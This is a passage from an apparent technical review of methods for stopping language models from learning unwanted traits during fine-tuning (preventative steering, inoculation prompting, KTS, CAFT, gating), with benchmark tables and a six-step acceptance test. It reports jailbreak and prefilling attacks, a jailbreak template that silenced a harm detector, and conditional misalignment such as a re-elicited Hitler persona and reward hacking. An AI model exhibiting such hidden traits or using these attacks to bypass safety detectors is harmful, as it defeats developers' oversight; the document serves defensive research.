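Testing both single-layer and all-layer steering on both kinds of data would distinguish between the first two explanations. For now, the new-facts result is more relevant to developers whose data are mostly accurate, and the other two results are more relevant to those whose data contain many fabrications.

### Why the audit can't rank the two methods

Tang and colleagues also tested always-on steering, which at first glance seems to work much better than preventative steering. It reduced both traits to below 6% on every model, while preventative steering with a coefficient of 3 left them between 28% and 95%.

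But the researchers applied always-on steering to the original models, which scored between 4% and 34% on the traits, and preventative steering while training on data that raised those scores to between 89% and 100%. Keeping a well-behaved model well behaved is much easier than stopping a model from learning the traits from its training data. A fair test would be to fine-tune the model without preventative steering and then subtract the vector while the model is in use, as Chen and Arditi did.

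The audit also measured only the trait and coherence for always-on steering, so it can't show which method damages refusal more. Coherence under always-on steering stayed above 89% in all cases but one: steering against hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B at a coefficient of 3 cut it to 40%.

Each point in the audit comes from a single training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary with a different random seed. This matters little for the largest effects, because attack success fell in many of the 12 models trained separately with steering in each sweep. Small changes and the exact shape of a curve are less certain. On Llama, for example, attack success with the hallucination vector fell to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0% at 3. The rise could be a real effect of stronger steering or a difference between runs.

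The researchers also chose the layers for the 14-billion-parameter model by scaling up those of the smaller Qwen model. Layers chosen by experiment might have given better results.

### Choosing the training coefficient

A developer needs to see the benefit and the damage over a range of coefficients. The results above suggest plotting at least these measurements, all with the vector removed:

- The unwanted trait.
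- The wanted learning, such as accuracy on the new facts or the new task.
- General capability and coherence.
- Compliance with harmful requests, on at least two benchmarks.
- Refusals of harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous.
- A few related traits, such as optimism or confidence, that the developer wants to keep.

Each plot should also show the original model and the model fine-tuned without steering. A developer needs the original model to tell whether steering preserved a behaviour or pushed it past its original level, and the model fine-tuned without steering to distinguish damage caused by the training data from damage caused by the vector.

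Wanted learning is the easiest item to leave out, because it needs a new test for each dataset. If the real task is hard to score, the developer can add a harmless habit to a copy of the data, as Grant and colleagues did with writing in capital letters. It helps to check first that the model learns the habit without steering. Two of Grant and colleagues' datasets had only 1,000 examples, and the unsteered models trained on them wrote less than 2% of their letters in capitals, so those tests couldn't show whether the vector blocked the habit.

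The developer can set limits before looking at the curves, then take the smallest coefficient that meets every limit. Suppose the evil score must be below 50 and the model must keep at least 75% capitals. In the earlier table for Qwen2.5-7B, only a coefficient of 1.5 qualifies, with an evil score of 45.7 and 80.5% capitals. If the evil score must be below 25, no coefficient in the table qualifies, because the model keeps at most 21.7% capitals. The developer would then have to clean the data, try another vector or layer, or use a different method.

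Grant and colleagues used a coefficient of 2 to compare two defences that weakened the harmless habit by similar amounts. That is a sensible way to compare methods, but it isn't a recommendation to accept losing half of what the model would otherwise learn from the data. How much loss is acceptable depends on how harmful the trait is and how valuable the wanted learning is.

A coarse set of coefficients, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, is enough to find where the curves are steep, and a developer can then add more runs there. In the capitals test, a developer who tried only 1 and 3 would have seen the share of capitals fall from 96.5% to 11.5% without learning that 1.5 preserved most of them. Testing only the two ends of the range could also miss a curve that changes direction, as attack success may have done on Llama.

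Once a coefficient looks good, the developer should retrain the model with a few different random seeds and test it on questions that weren't used to choose the coefficient. A setting that barely meets a limit on one set of questions may fail it on another. At a coefficient of 2, for example, the share of capitals was 50.8% on one set and 57.9% on another. Testing ten coefficients with three runs each would take about seven and a half hours of training on one graphics card, based on the 15 minutes per run that Grant and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter model.

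## Other ways to use training to reduce side effects

Preventative steering is one of several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Developers can also remove the trait's direction from the activations, add a prompt that asks for the trait, or change the data or the reward. Training can also prepare a model so that steering it later does less damage. The model is still steered while people use it, but its weights have adapted to the edit.

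### Training a model to tolerate steering

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, introduced an early method of this kind, called KL-then-steer (KTS). They fine-tuned Llama-2-chat-7B so that, on ordinary prompts, it would give nearly the same answers with a steering vector as the original model gave without one. The training loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, averaged over many vectors:

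loss = average over v of KL(trained model with v ‖ original model without v)

Suppose the original model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and steering changes them to 0.5 and 0.5. The loss is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If training brings the steered probabilities back to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04.

For each training batch, the researchers picked an unpleasant concept such as crime or anger and paired 5–10 sentences about it with sentences about harmless concepts such as tennis or science. They used the difference in mean activations between the two sets as the steering vector and multiplied it by a random number between −c and c, where c is the maximum strength. They added no vector in 12.5% of batches, which helped the model keep its quality without steering. Training a rank-128 adapter on 200,000 ordinary conversations took about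 12 hours on one graphics card.

Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks even after they trained a model to ignore it. They attribute this to the training prompts being ordinary questions that look nothing like jailbreaks. In effect, the model learns roughly when to ignore the vector. This suggests that the vector might protect less well against harmful requests written like ordinary questions.

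The researchers then steered the model towards refusing harmful requests. They tested jailbreaks held out from training and a stronger attack that puts the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer into the model's mouth (prefilling). MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored out of 10 by GPT-4, measured general helpfulness:

| Model | Steering strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefilling | MT-Bench |
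|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KTS | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Preference training | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KTS and preference training | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

Steering that cut the jailbreak success rate to about 17.6% lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 1.86 points, but left the KTS model only 0.10 points below the original's unsteered score. KTS had a smaller advantage against prefilling attacks, where reducing the success rate to 74% still lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.36 points.

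But the effect on jailbreaks was small in both cases, and ordinary preference training on the same harmlessness data did better without any steering. The paper's headline result, a 44% reduction in jailbreaks, comes from combining KTS with preference training. The combination in the table reduced jailbreaks by about a third, and a version with a smaller adapter reduced the jailbreak rate by 48%, to 10.6%, with an MT-Bench score of 6.10.

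KTS did better against sycophancy, although the researchers had not trained the model on sycophancy vectors. They gave both the original model and the KTS model multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a random answer. At a steering strength of 1, the original model chose the user's suggestion 41% of the time and the correct answer 37% of the time. The KTS model chose the user's suggestion 35% of the time and the correct answer 41% of the time. One training run can therefore make a model more tolerant of vectors that were not used in training.

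### Adding a gate to the trained model

Stickland and colleagues also tested KTS with a gate. In the formula from the section on thresholds, the average damage is f × D, where f is the false trigger rate and D is the damage when the gate fires by mistake. A gate lowers f and KTS lowers D, so using both should reduce the average damage more than using either alone.

The measured losses fit the formula closely. A linear probe wrongly flagged 20% of the MT-Bench conversations. Always-on steering at a strength of 0.5 lowered the original model's score by 0.48 points, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.10 with the gate, which matches the measured loss. For the KTS model, always-on steering lowered the score by 0.20 from its own unsteered score, and the predicted and measured losses with the gate were both 0.04.

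The gate also removed most of steering's safety benefit. It flagged 67% of the prompts in the safety test, and 19.6% of jailbreaks on the KTS model succeeded, compared with 17.7% with always-on steering and 20.4% without steering. Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier with about as many parameters as the model, flagged none of the MT-Bench conversations and 70% of the safety prompts. With Llama Guard 2 as the gate, the KTS model kept its full MT-Bench score, but 19.2% of jailbreaks succeeded.

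The probe would also be awkward to use in practice. It reads layer 20, but the steering covers layers 2–22, so most of the steered layers have already run before the probe can flag a prompt. The researchers simulated the gate by choosing between steered and unsteered outputs. A real system would have to process each flagged prompt a second time or steer only the last few layers.

### Replacing the layer where steering happens

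In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead prepare the model with supervised transcoder replacement, which swaps one layer's MLP for a transcoder. A transcoder is a much wider network that learns to produce the same output as the MLP while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. If each unit represents something narrower than an ordinary neuron does, a developer can change the units for one behaviour while disturbing fewer other behaviours.

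The transcoder computes a list of unit values z from the MLP's input x, then turns them into an output y:

z = φ(xW₁ + b₁)

y = zW₂ + b₂

The function φ sets most of the values to zero. On the Gemma models, the transcoder has 65,536 units, but steering can change only 256 of them, which the researchers select by comparing examples of the target behaviour with examples of its opposite. They then train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector. The loss has three equally weighted parts:

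- With the vector on, the model should show more of the target behaviour.
- With the vector on, its answers to harmful requests should match those of the original model.
- With the vector off, all its answers should match those of the original model.

The rest of the model stays frozen during training. Afterward, the researchers freeze the transcoder too, discard the temporary vector, and use an existing steering method to find a new one. That method needs no separate safety objective because they have already trained the transcoder to protect the model's responses to harmful requests.

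Yu and colleagues steered towards corrigibility, measured by how much probability the model gives to the more corrigible of two answers. They trained the protection on harmful requests from one dataset, SALAD-Bench, and tested it on 1,073 requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT. The table shows the results for a vector trained directly on the target behaviour. Each cell gives the corrigibility score, then the attack success rate, both in percent:

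| Model | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | Replacement, unsteered | Replacement, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.1 / 11.4 | 79.7 / 42.5 | 78.5 / 10.9 | 79.6 / 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 / 17.2 | 74.1 / 20.4 | 79.3 / 16.3 | 84.7 / 15.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.2 / 10.9 | 82.0 / 35.0 | 78.2 / 11.1 | 84.1 / 12.9 |

On each of the two Gemma models, the replacement removed about 90% of the increase in attack success that steering had caused. A plain difference-in-means vector also did much less damage on all three models. The replacement added little on Llama with OPIUM, a steering method that already includes a safety objective. Attack success fell only from 17.4% to 16.5%, a difference that could be noise.

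The replacement changes the target behaviour even without steering, which complicates the comparison. On Gemma-3-12B, it raised corrigibility from 73.2% to 78.2%, and the vector then added 5.9 points, compared with 8.9 on the original model. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector added 1.1 points instead of 2.6. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from steering having less effect. The researchers used a coefficient of 2 throughout, so their results can't show how much damage the original model would suffer if steering were weakened to match this smaller effect.

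The protection also covers only what the training included. The three test sets were new but contained the same kind of plain harmful request as the training data. Yu and colleagues targeted only corrigibility and report no tests of jailbreaks, over-refusal or general capability. A developer would have to train a new transcoder for each model and probably for each new target, whereas one KTS model worked with two steering goals.

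### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. It removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning, using the removal formula from the first section, and stops removing them after training. The two-dimensional example shows how this differs from preventative steering. The model's evil component a starts at 2, and fitting the data requires 7. Preventative steering adds to a, so training still adjusts it, and the final value depends on the coefficient. With CAFT, the later layers receive a component of 0 whatever the value of a. Changing a can't reduce the error, so training leaves it at 2. CAFT has no coefficient to choose and doesn't overshoot, but the model can still learn the trait through the remaining directions.

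According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT cut emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training data, about tenfold on two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. Its main drawback is the work of finding the right directions. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and have people identify which features represent the unwanted trait. Another is to fine-tune the model once without protection and find the directions along which its activations changed most. Preventative steering, by contrast, needs only a vector that produces the trait.

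CAFT may partly work as preventative steering, because it sets a component to zero, which isn't always the neutral value. If the model's evil component is normally −3, setting it to zero moves the activation 3 units towards evil. Chen, Arditi and colleagues suggested this explanation for CAFT's success against evil and sycophancy.

The CAFT researchers later tested the two effects separately on both of their models. On one model, moving the activations while leaving the training signal intact worked almost as well as full CAFT. On the other, moving the activations had no effect, but blocking only the training signal gave most of the benefit. So neither explanation is enough alone. The number of directions probably matters too, since blocking the signal along a single direction barely helped in Grant and colleagues' experiment.

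### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting trains a model on examples with an added prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. Two groups developed it independently and published papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce sycophancy, toxicity and reward hacking, and found that prompts that bring out the trait more strongly in the original model tend to protect against it better. Tan and colleagues (2025) explain the method in a similar way to how preventative steering is usually explained, except that a prompt supplies the trait instead of a vector.

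The method needs no access to activations, so it also works on closed models that customers can fine-tune only through a company's service. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a drop in emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3% on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

A single prompt protected the model much better than several did. Grant and colleagues put one prompt, drawn at random from a fixed list, in front of each conversation in their evil data. Qwen2.5-7B ended with an evil score of 91.7 without protection, 1.7 with a list of one prompt, 31.6 with three prompts and 75.7 with ten. The training signal at each step was similar for a list and for its individual prompts, so they suspect that a single prompt is so effective because of consistency from one step to the next.

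The prompt's wording also matters. Neutral instructions or random facts weren't enough, leaving at least 95% of the trait on average. Prompts for a different trait were sometimes enough, and those asking for sycophancy left 12.1 to 84.0 points of evil.

A single prompt can also block traits it doesn't describe. In Grant and colleagues' capitals test, the evil prompt left only 2% of the capitals habit that the model would otherwise have learned, and a prompt that asked only for capitals left 18% of the evil trait.

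How selective a prompt is depends partly on the training recipe. In a similar test, the researchers trained the model on Spanish answers in capitals with a prompt that asked only for Spanish, so that ideally it would learn the capitals and not the Spanish. With their usual recipe, which also trains the model to predict the user's text and the prompt, the model learned 35% of the capitals habit. It learned 92% when trained only on the answers and 98% with Tan and colleagues' full recipe, while still learning almost no Spanish. The answers in those runs were translations, and when the model had written the Spanish answers itself, even the full recipe preserved only 58% of the capitals habit. A recipe that is selective on one dataset may therefore not be selective on another.

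### Inoculation compared with preventative steering

The capitals test also allows a comparison at similar cost. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods produced these results:

| Protection | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Inoculation, 10 prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Steering, coefficient 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Inoculation, 5 prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Steering, coefficient 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
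| Inoculation, 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Steering, coefficient 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Inoculation, 1 prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Steering, coefficient 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

When the model kept about 80% or 97% of its capitals, steering left the evil score 16 to 20 points lower. The methods were about equal at stronger settings. For this model and trait, steering is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to preserve most of the harmless habit.

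The result doesn't carry over to other models and traits. The next table gives the trait score and the share of capitals, at settings the researchers chose to make the loss of capitals as similar as they could:

| Model and trait | No protection | Inoculation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 98.0 / 99% | 28.7 / 30% | 38.9 / 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 99.8 / 99% | 61.5 / 40% | 96.0 / 65% |
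| Qwen3-4B, evil | 91.1 / 100% | 8.7 / 75% | 42.0 / 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, evil | 94.1 / 100% | 69.8 / 87% | 67.6 / 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 93.4 / 100% | 2.5 / 83% | 49.1 / 97% |

Inoculation worked much better than steering on Llama. When the researchers trained the model on the ordinary evil data, without capitals, its evil score was 90.9 without protection, 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with a single inoculation prompt. Inoculation also blocked more of the capitals habit, but stronger steering still didn't match its evil score. A steering coefficient of 9 left a score of 23.1 and lowered coherence to 78.6, compared with 96.6 for inoculation. On hallucination, where steering barely worked, inoculation removed more than a third of the trait but also blocked most of the capitals.

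Steering clearly works better than inoculation when the model already has the trait. When Grant and colleagues retrained their evil model on the same data, steering lowered its evil score by 61.0 points compared with no protection, while inoculation with three prompts lowered it by only 0.7. No single prompt lowered it by more than 1.6 points. Inoculation did slightly better on a model with a milder evil score of 34.3. Single prompts lowered that score by 8.7 points on average, though nearly half of that drop also occurred without protection, while steering lowered the score to 2.1.

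The two-dimensional example suggests why. A model that already has an evil component of 7 fits the evil data, so a prompt asking for evil adds little and leaves little for training to correct. Adding a steering vector still makes the model overshoot the data, so training moves it in the opposite direction.

The same difference can make inoculation the better choice when developers want to keep a trait at its normal level. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on optimistic answers, inoculation left its optimism at 78.5, close to the original 77.7, whereas steering pushed it well below that.

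An informal study posted on an online forum found that steering could limit sycophancy better than inoculation, depending on how the researchers made the steering vector. They trained Gemma 2B Instruct on maths problems in which the user had already proposed the right answer, which also taught the model to agree with wrong answers. Steering with a vector built from prompts close to the task left the model less sycophantic than inoculation did and didn't make it worse at maths. A vector built from less closely matched prompts did worse than inoculation.

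*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model with a low trait score after inoculation can still show the trait when a later prompt resembles the one used in training.

### Changing the reward or the data

In preference training, developers can also correct the reward directly. Bhalla and colleagues subtract a score for the unwanted trait:

new reward = old reward − λ × trait score

Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and a flattery score of 1.0, while a plain answer has a reward of 1.5 and a flattery score of 0.2. Subtracting λ times the flattery score, with λ = 1, changes the rewards to 1.0 and 1.3, so training favours the plain answer. The trait score can come from a probe or from the activation's projection onto a trait vector. Unlike preventative steering, this method doesn't modify activations during training, but it depends on an accurate score, and a model might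 learn to flatter in ways that the score misses.

Another option is to remove the training examples, or just the words in them, that show the trait. When Bhalla and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B unwanted traits in the experiment described earlier, they compared steering, reward correction, inoculation and the removal of individual tokens. All four generally reduced the traits substantially, but removing tokens was less reliable for broad ones. This makes sense because a trait like overconfidence depends on the tone of a whole answer, which deleting a few words may not change.

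Developers can also stop training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends this as a defense against emergent misalignment because it doesn't require new data or access to the model's activations, and developers can combine it with the other methods.

### Steering only on flagged training examples

Preventative steering normally adds the vector to every training example, even if only a few show the trait. A gate could restrict the vector to those examples. No published test of this idea seems to exist, but the two-dimensional example shows how it might help.

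Suppose an evil component of 7 fits 5% of the examples best, and the model's normal value of 2 fits the rest. Ordinary training settles at the average, 0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.25. Adding a vector of length 5 to every example during training lowers the final component by 5, to −2.75, the kind of overshoot Chen and Arditi saw on harmless data. Adding it only to the evil examples leaves the component at 2, because the vector supplies the extra 5 for those examples and the others already fit at 2.

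How much a gate helps would depend on the classifier that flags the examples. If the classifier misses 50 of 500 harmful examples, the model trains on those 50 without protection. A gate also wouldn't help much when every example mixes the wanted and unwanted lessons, as in the capitals test. Its main advantage over filtering would be that the model could still learn something useful from the flagged examples.

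### Use in production training

Grant and colleagues say that steering and inoculation during training have succeeded in practice, and cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. That citation alone doesn't show whether any developer has used either method to train a released model. The experiments described here don't show this either, because all of them are research runs, mostly on small open models.

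Results from these runs may not carry over to the training of commercial models, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues tested inoculation only in supervised fine-tuning, where the answers are fixed in advance. When Kaczér and colleagues tried preventative steering with reinforcement learning, adding the vector sometimes stopped the model from learning its task at all.

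## Testing whether an edit is specific

Before using a gated edit or a model trained with steering, a developer needs to check that only the intended behaviour has changed. The six tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, and each can expose a failure that the earlier ones miss. Every score needs a baseline for comparison, as explained earlier.

### An acceptance test in six steps

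1. Held-out target prompts are new examples of the behaviour the edit should change. They expose an edit that works only on prompts like those used to build it. The test should also look for the right behaviour, not just the absence of the wrong one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained with inoculation prompts rarely went on to correct a user's false claim.
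2. Near misses, such as safe questions that sound dangerous, expose over-triggering and overcorrection. For an edit against sycophancy, they include users who are right, because a model that disagrees with everyone would also get a low sycophancy score.
3. Unrelated tasks expose lost ability. They should include long written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. For a training-time edit, they should also include whatever the training data were meant to teach.
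4. Related behaviours, such as refusal, honesty and bias, expose entanglement. Each one needs more than one benchmark, since safety benchmarks moved in opposite directions in the audit by Tang and colleagues.
5. Changed contexts repeat the earlier tests in other languages, under other system prompts, in long conversations and in settings that resemble the training data. They expose thresholds that don't transfer and traits that are hidden instead of absent.
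6. Adversarial prompts repeat the safety tests with jailbreaks, including some adapted to the edited model. They expose safeguards that work only when nobody is trying to get around them.

An edit that fails the first step isn't worth testing further. Passing the first four steps is only weak evidence that an edit will pass the last two, which most published evaluations leave out.

The developer should also repeat the test after any later training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) covers edits that researchers built permanently into the weights of five models. Further fine-tuning sometimes reversed the steered behaviour even though the changes to the weights remained, so checking for those changes can't replace testing the model's behaviour.

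### What happens under attack

Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless prompts. Their training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, which should have taught the vectors to leave those refusals alone. They then put each of 25 jailbreaks in front of each of 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that a safety classifier judged harmless, with the range over the steering methods:

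| Model | Plain harmful requests, unsteered | Plain, steered | With jailbreaks, unsteered | With jailbreaks, steered | Resistance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 87–98 | 55 | 25–36 | 35–55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 85–93 | 60 | 42–48 | 20–30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 87–96 | 92 | 77–84 | 8–16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | 96 | 60 | 44–50 | 17–27% |

The last column is relative to the unsteered model. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the worst method lowered the share of harmless replies by 30 percentage points, which is 55% of the original 55. (The jailbreak figures for Qwen leave out the directly trained vector that halved its MMLU score. That vector cost only 5 points of resistance, but it also did little to reduce over-refusal.)

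Steering significantly reduced refusals of plain harmful requests in only four of the 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who stopped at step 4 would probably have accepted most of these edits.

Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in Qwen's activations at layer 20. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front had activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer prompts in that region will therefore affect these harmful requests too. Their plot shows only two dimensions, so it supports this explanation without proving it. The explanation is also consistent with the finding that the methods that reduced over-refusal most tended to lose the most resistance to jailbreaks.

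Edits that don't target refusal can have the same problem. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors entirely from harmless data. The first made models more compliant and was built with the CAST recipe for a refusal vector, but with the sign reversed. The second made models answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both vectors had the intended effect. On Gemma-7B, for example, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18% to 1%, and valid JSON answers rose from 69% to 81%.

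But Xiong and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on all three models they tested, with success rates above 80% in some cases. They attribute the increase to the first few tokens of the answer. A model that starts with a refusal usually goes on refusing, and both vectors made other openings more likely. Even an edit to formatting therefore needs safety tests.

### Whether a gate would help

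Goyal and Daumé applied their edits to every input, and so did Xiong and colleagues. A gate could prevent the damage if it stayed closed on jailbreaks, but that may be hard. A gate for reducing over-refusal has to open on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and a successful jailbreak makes a harmful prompt look harmless. The overlap in activations that misdirects the vector could also make the gate open on jailbreaks. For the JSON edit, a gate that opens on requests for JSON would also open on harmful ones.

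Bosco and Srinivasan tested a gated edit under attack, but their edit adds refusals instead of removing them. An attack optimised against the whole system raised the attack success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%. A similar attack on the edit with the gate held open failed completely, so the weakness was in the detector that controls the gate. On one model, a well-known jailbreak template cut the detector's firing rate on harmful prompts from 100% to 0%.

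The detector can also fire on harmless prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan trained one only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, and it fired on every harmless prompt they put in a jailbreak template. If they had put only harmful requests in templates, its detection would have looked perfect.

The consequences of these mistakes depend on what the edit does. An attacker who gets past a gate that adds refusals gets the unsteered model, but one who opens a gate that removes refusals may get a model that is less safe than the unsteered one. Edits that remove refusals therefore need a stricter test, and Bosco and Srinivasan's result can't show whether such an edit would pass it.

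Developers should also report results for fixed attacks separately from results for attacks adapted to the steered model. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a learned defence whose edit depends on the activation. Adapted attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, though still much less often than attacks on the unsteered model. Reporting only the fixed attacks would have overstated the protection.

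### Control vectors

A steering vector might change a behaviour merely by disturbing the model. To check this, researchers replace it with a control vector of the same length but a different direction, and leave everything else unchanged.

Grant and colleagues ran two such controls while training Qwen2.5-7B on their evil data. With a random vector, the model learned 98% as much of the evil trait as it did without protection, and with a sycophancy vector it learned 95% as much. With the evil vector at the same length, it learned 36% as much, so the vector's direction matters.

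The random vector shows the effect of a disturbance the same size as the edit. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given vector, so it barely overlaps with the features a model uses. The sycophancy vector follows a direction the model does use, so it tests whether the edit's effect depends on the particular trait chosen.

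Yang and colleagues made a third kind of control by shuffling the labels on their training examples and then taking the difference in means as usual. This keeps the subject matter and style of the data and removes only the concept. The two shuffled groups can have nearly the same mean, which makes the control vector very short, so a developer should rescale it to the length of the real vector. Otherwise, the control may look harmless only because it is short.

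Controls are most informative when researchers count individual prompts. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), researchers steered a model to rely on the text in its prompt, using 137 questions. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Edit | Questions helped | Questions hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, coefficient 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Steering, coefficient 25 | 16 | 2 |
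| Matched random vector | 2 | 4 |

The net gain was 14 questions at both strengths, so an average would not have shown that the stronger edit had started to do harm.

### A control for the gate

A gate should be compared with a control that fires at random at the same overall rate, because any gate reduces damage simply by steering less often.

Suppose always-on steering raises refusals by 40 points on harmful prompts and by 60 points on near misses. A gate fires on 90% of the first and 5% of the second. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the gate fires on 47.5% of prompts overall. Assuming steering has the same effect on the prompts the gate selects as on the others, the results are:

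| Edit | More refusals of harmful prompts | More refusals of near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | +40 | +60 |
| Gated | +36 | +3 |
| Random gate, same rate | +19 | +28.5 |

The random gate halves both the damage and the benefit without detecting anything. The real gate's contribution is the difference between the last two rows. If those rows were about equal, the real gate would be no better than the random one.

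The simplest way to run this control is to record the real gate's decisions and shuffle them among the prompts. If the gate sets the edit's strength at each token, the developer can shuffle the strengths among tokens. This control would have been a useful check on the SteeringSafety gates that may have been barely selective.

A random gate is easy to beat, though, so a harder baseline is a gate that fires at the same rate using only surface features, such as a list of dangerous-sounding words. If the real gate does no better than the word list on near misses, it probably hasn't learned to detect harm.

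### Traits that are hidden instead of absent

A model can stop showing an unwanted trait in ordinary tests but still show it in contexts that resemble its training. As described earlier, the evil score of Grant and colleagues' protected model depended partly on the system prompt. The same change of prompt had an even larger effect on some models they had trained with sycophancy prompts, which are a poor match for evil data. It lowered those models' evil scores by 51.1 points, compared with 6.7 for the unprotected model.

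Changing the system prompt between training and testing can reduce emergent misalignment even without a defence. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) trained models on insecure code under one ordinary system prompt and tested them under another. The models showed much less emergent misalignment than when the two prompts matched. In some of the paper's other experiments, an irrelevant prompt during training also suppressed traits, apparently because the model tied what it learned to that prompt.

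Grant and colleagues disagree with Riché and Warncke about how much an irrelevant prompt can do. Grant's group found little effect from neutral prompts and random facts. The effect probably depends on the set-up. Riché and Warncke's own results varied, and irrelevant prompts strengthened the traits in their test with Spanish and capital letters. They also had only one training run per data point.

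The broadest evidence on hidden traits comes from *Conditional misalignment*, which covers three common defences. In each case, the models looked safe on standard questions:

- The first defence mixes harmful data with harmless data. Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the person was on a fishing trip. A mix containing 90% insecure code produced harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, and 25.0% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code.
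- The second defence adds harmless training afterwards. After 10,000 harmless examples, harmful answers were about ten times as common with the code prompt as without it, although the rate was only 0.41%.
- The third defence is inoculation prompting. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that would normally make it claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used a particular format. Inoculation reduced this to almost zero in most runs. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. Even a system prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona out.

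The inoculation prompt may not always act as a trigger. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection remained when the test included the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of those of another model reduced the rate of harmful answers under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%.

None of these three defences is preventative steering, so it is unclear how often steering hides a trait in the same way. The two-dimensional example gives some reason for optimism. The evil component was 2 in the original model, 7 after ordinary fine-tuning and −3 after fine-tuning with a steering coefficient of 2. A context that adds 5 would bring the original model to 7 but the protected model only to 2. Adding the training vector again would still bring the protected model to 7, because it learned to fit the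 evil data in that state. In this example the trait is harder to elicit but still present, though real models could differ.

A developer should test for the trait under the system prompt used in training, the one users will get, and several unrelated ones. The test should also include questions that share the training data's format and subject area. The developer should report the worst score, since an average could hide a context where the trait returns in full.

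### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

A single training run can be misleading because results can vary with the random seed. In the inoculation experiment with the Hitler persona, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in their seed. One kept the persona even without a system prompt. Among the other nine, a system prompt asking the model to be funny when role-playing produced the persona in 0% of answers from some models and 90% from others.

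Many published error bars don't cover variation between training runs. Grant and colleagues report an evil score of 33.3 for preventative steering, with a standard error of 2.0. They calculated that error over 200 answers from one trained model, so it reflects how precisely they measured that model, but not how much the score would change if they trained another.

Even for one model, the standard error may be too small. The 200 answers come from 20 questions with ten answers each, and answers to the same question tend to be similar. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question and m is the number of answers per question, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

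√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the standard error rises from 2.0 to about 3.8. The same applies to Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 adversarial prompts, which contain only 25 different jailbreaks. Adding harmful requests would make the average over those 25 jailbreaks more precise, but wouldn't show how the model handles a new one.

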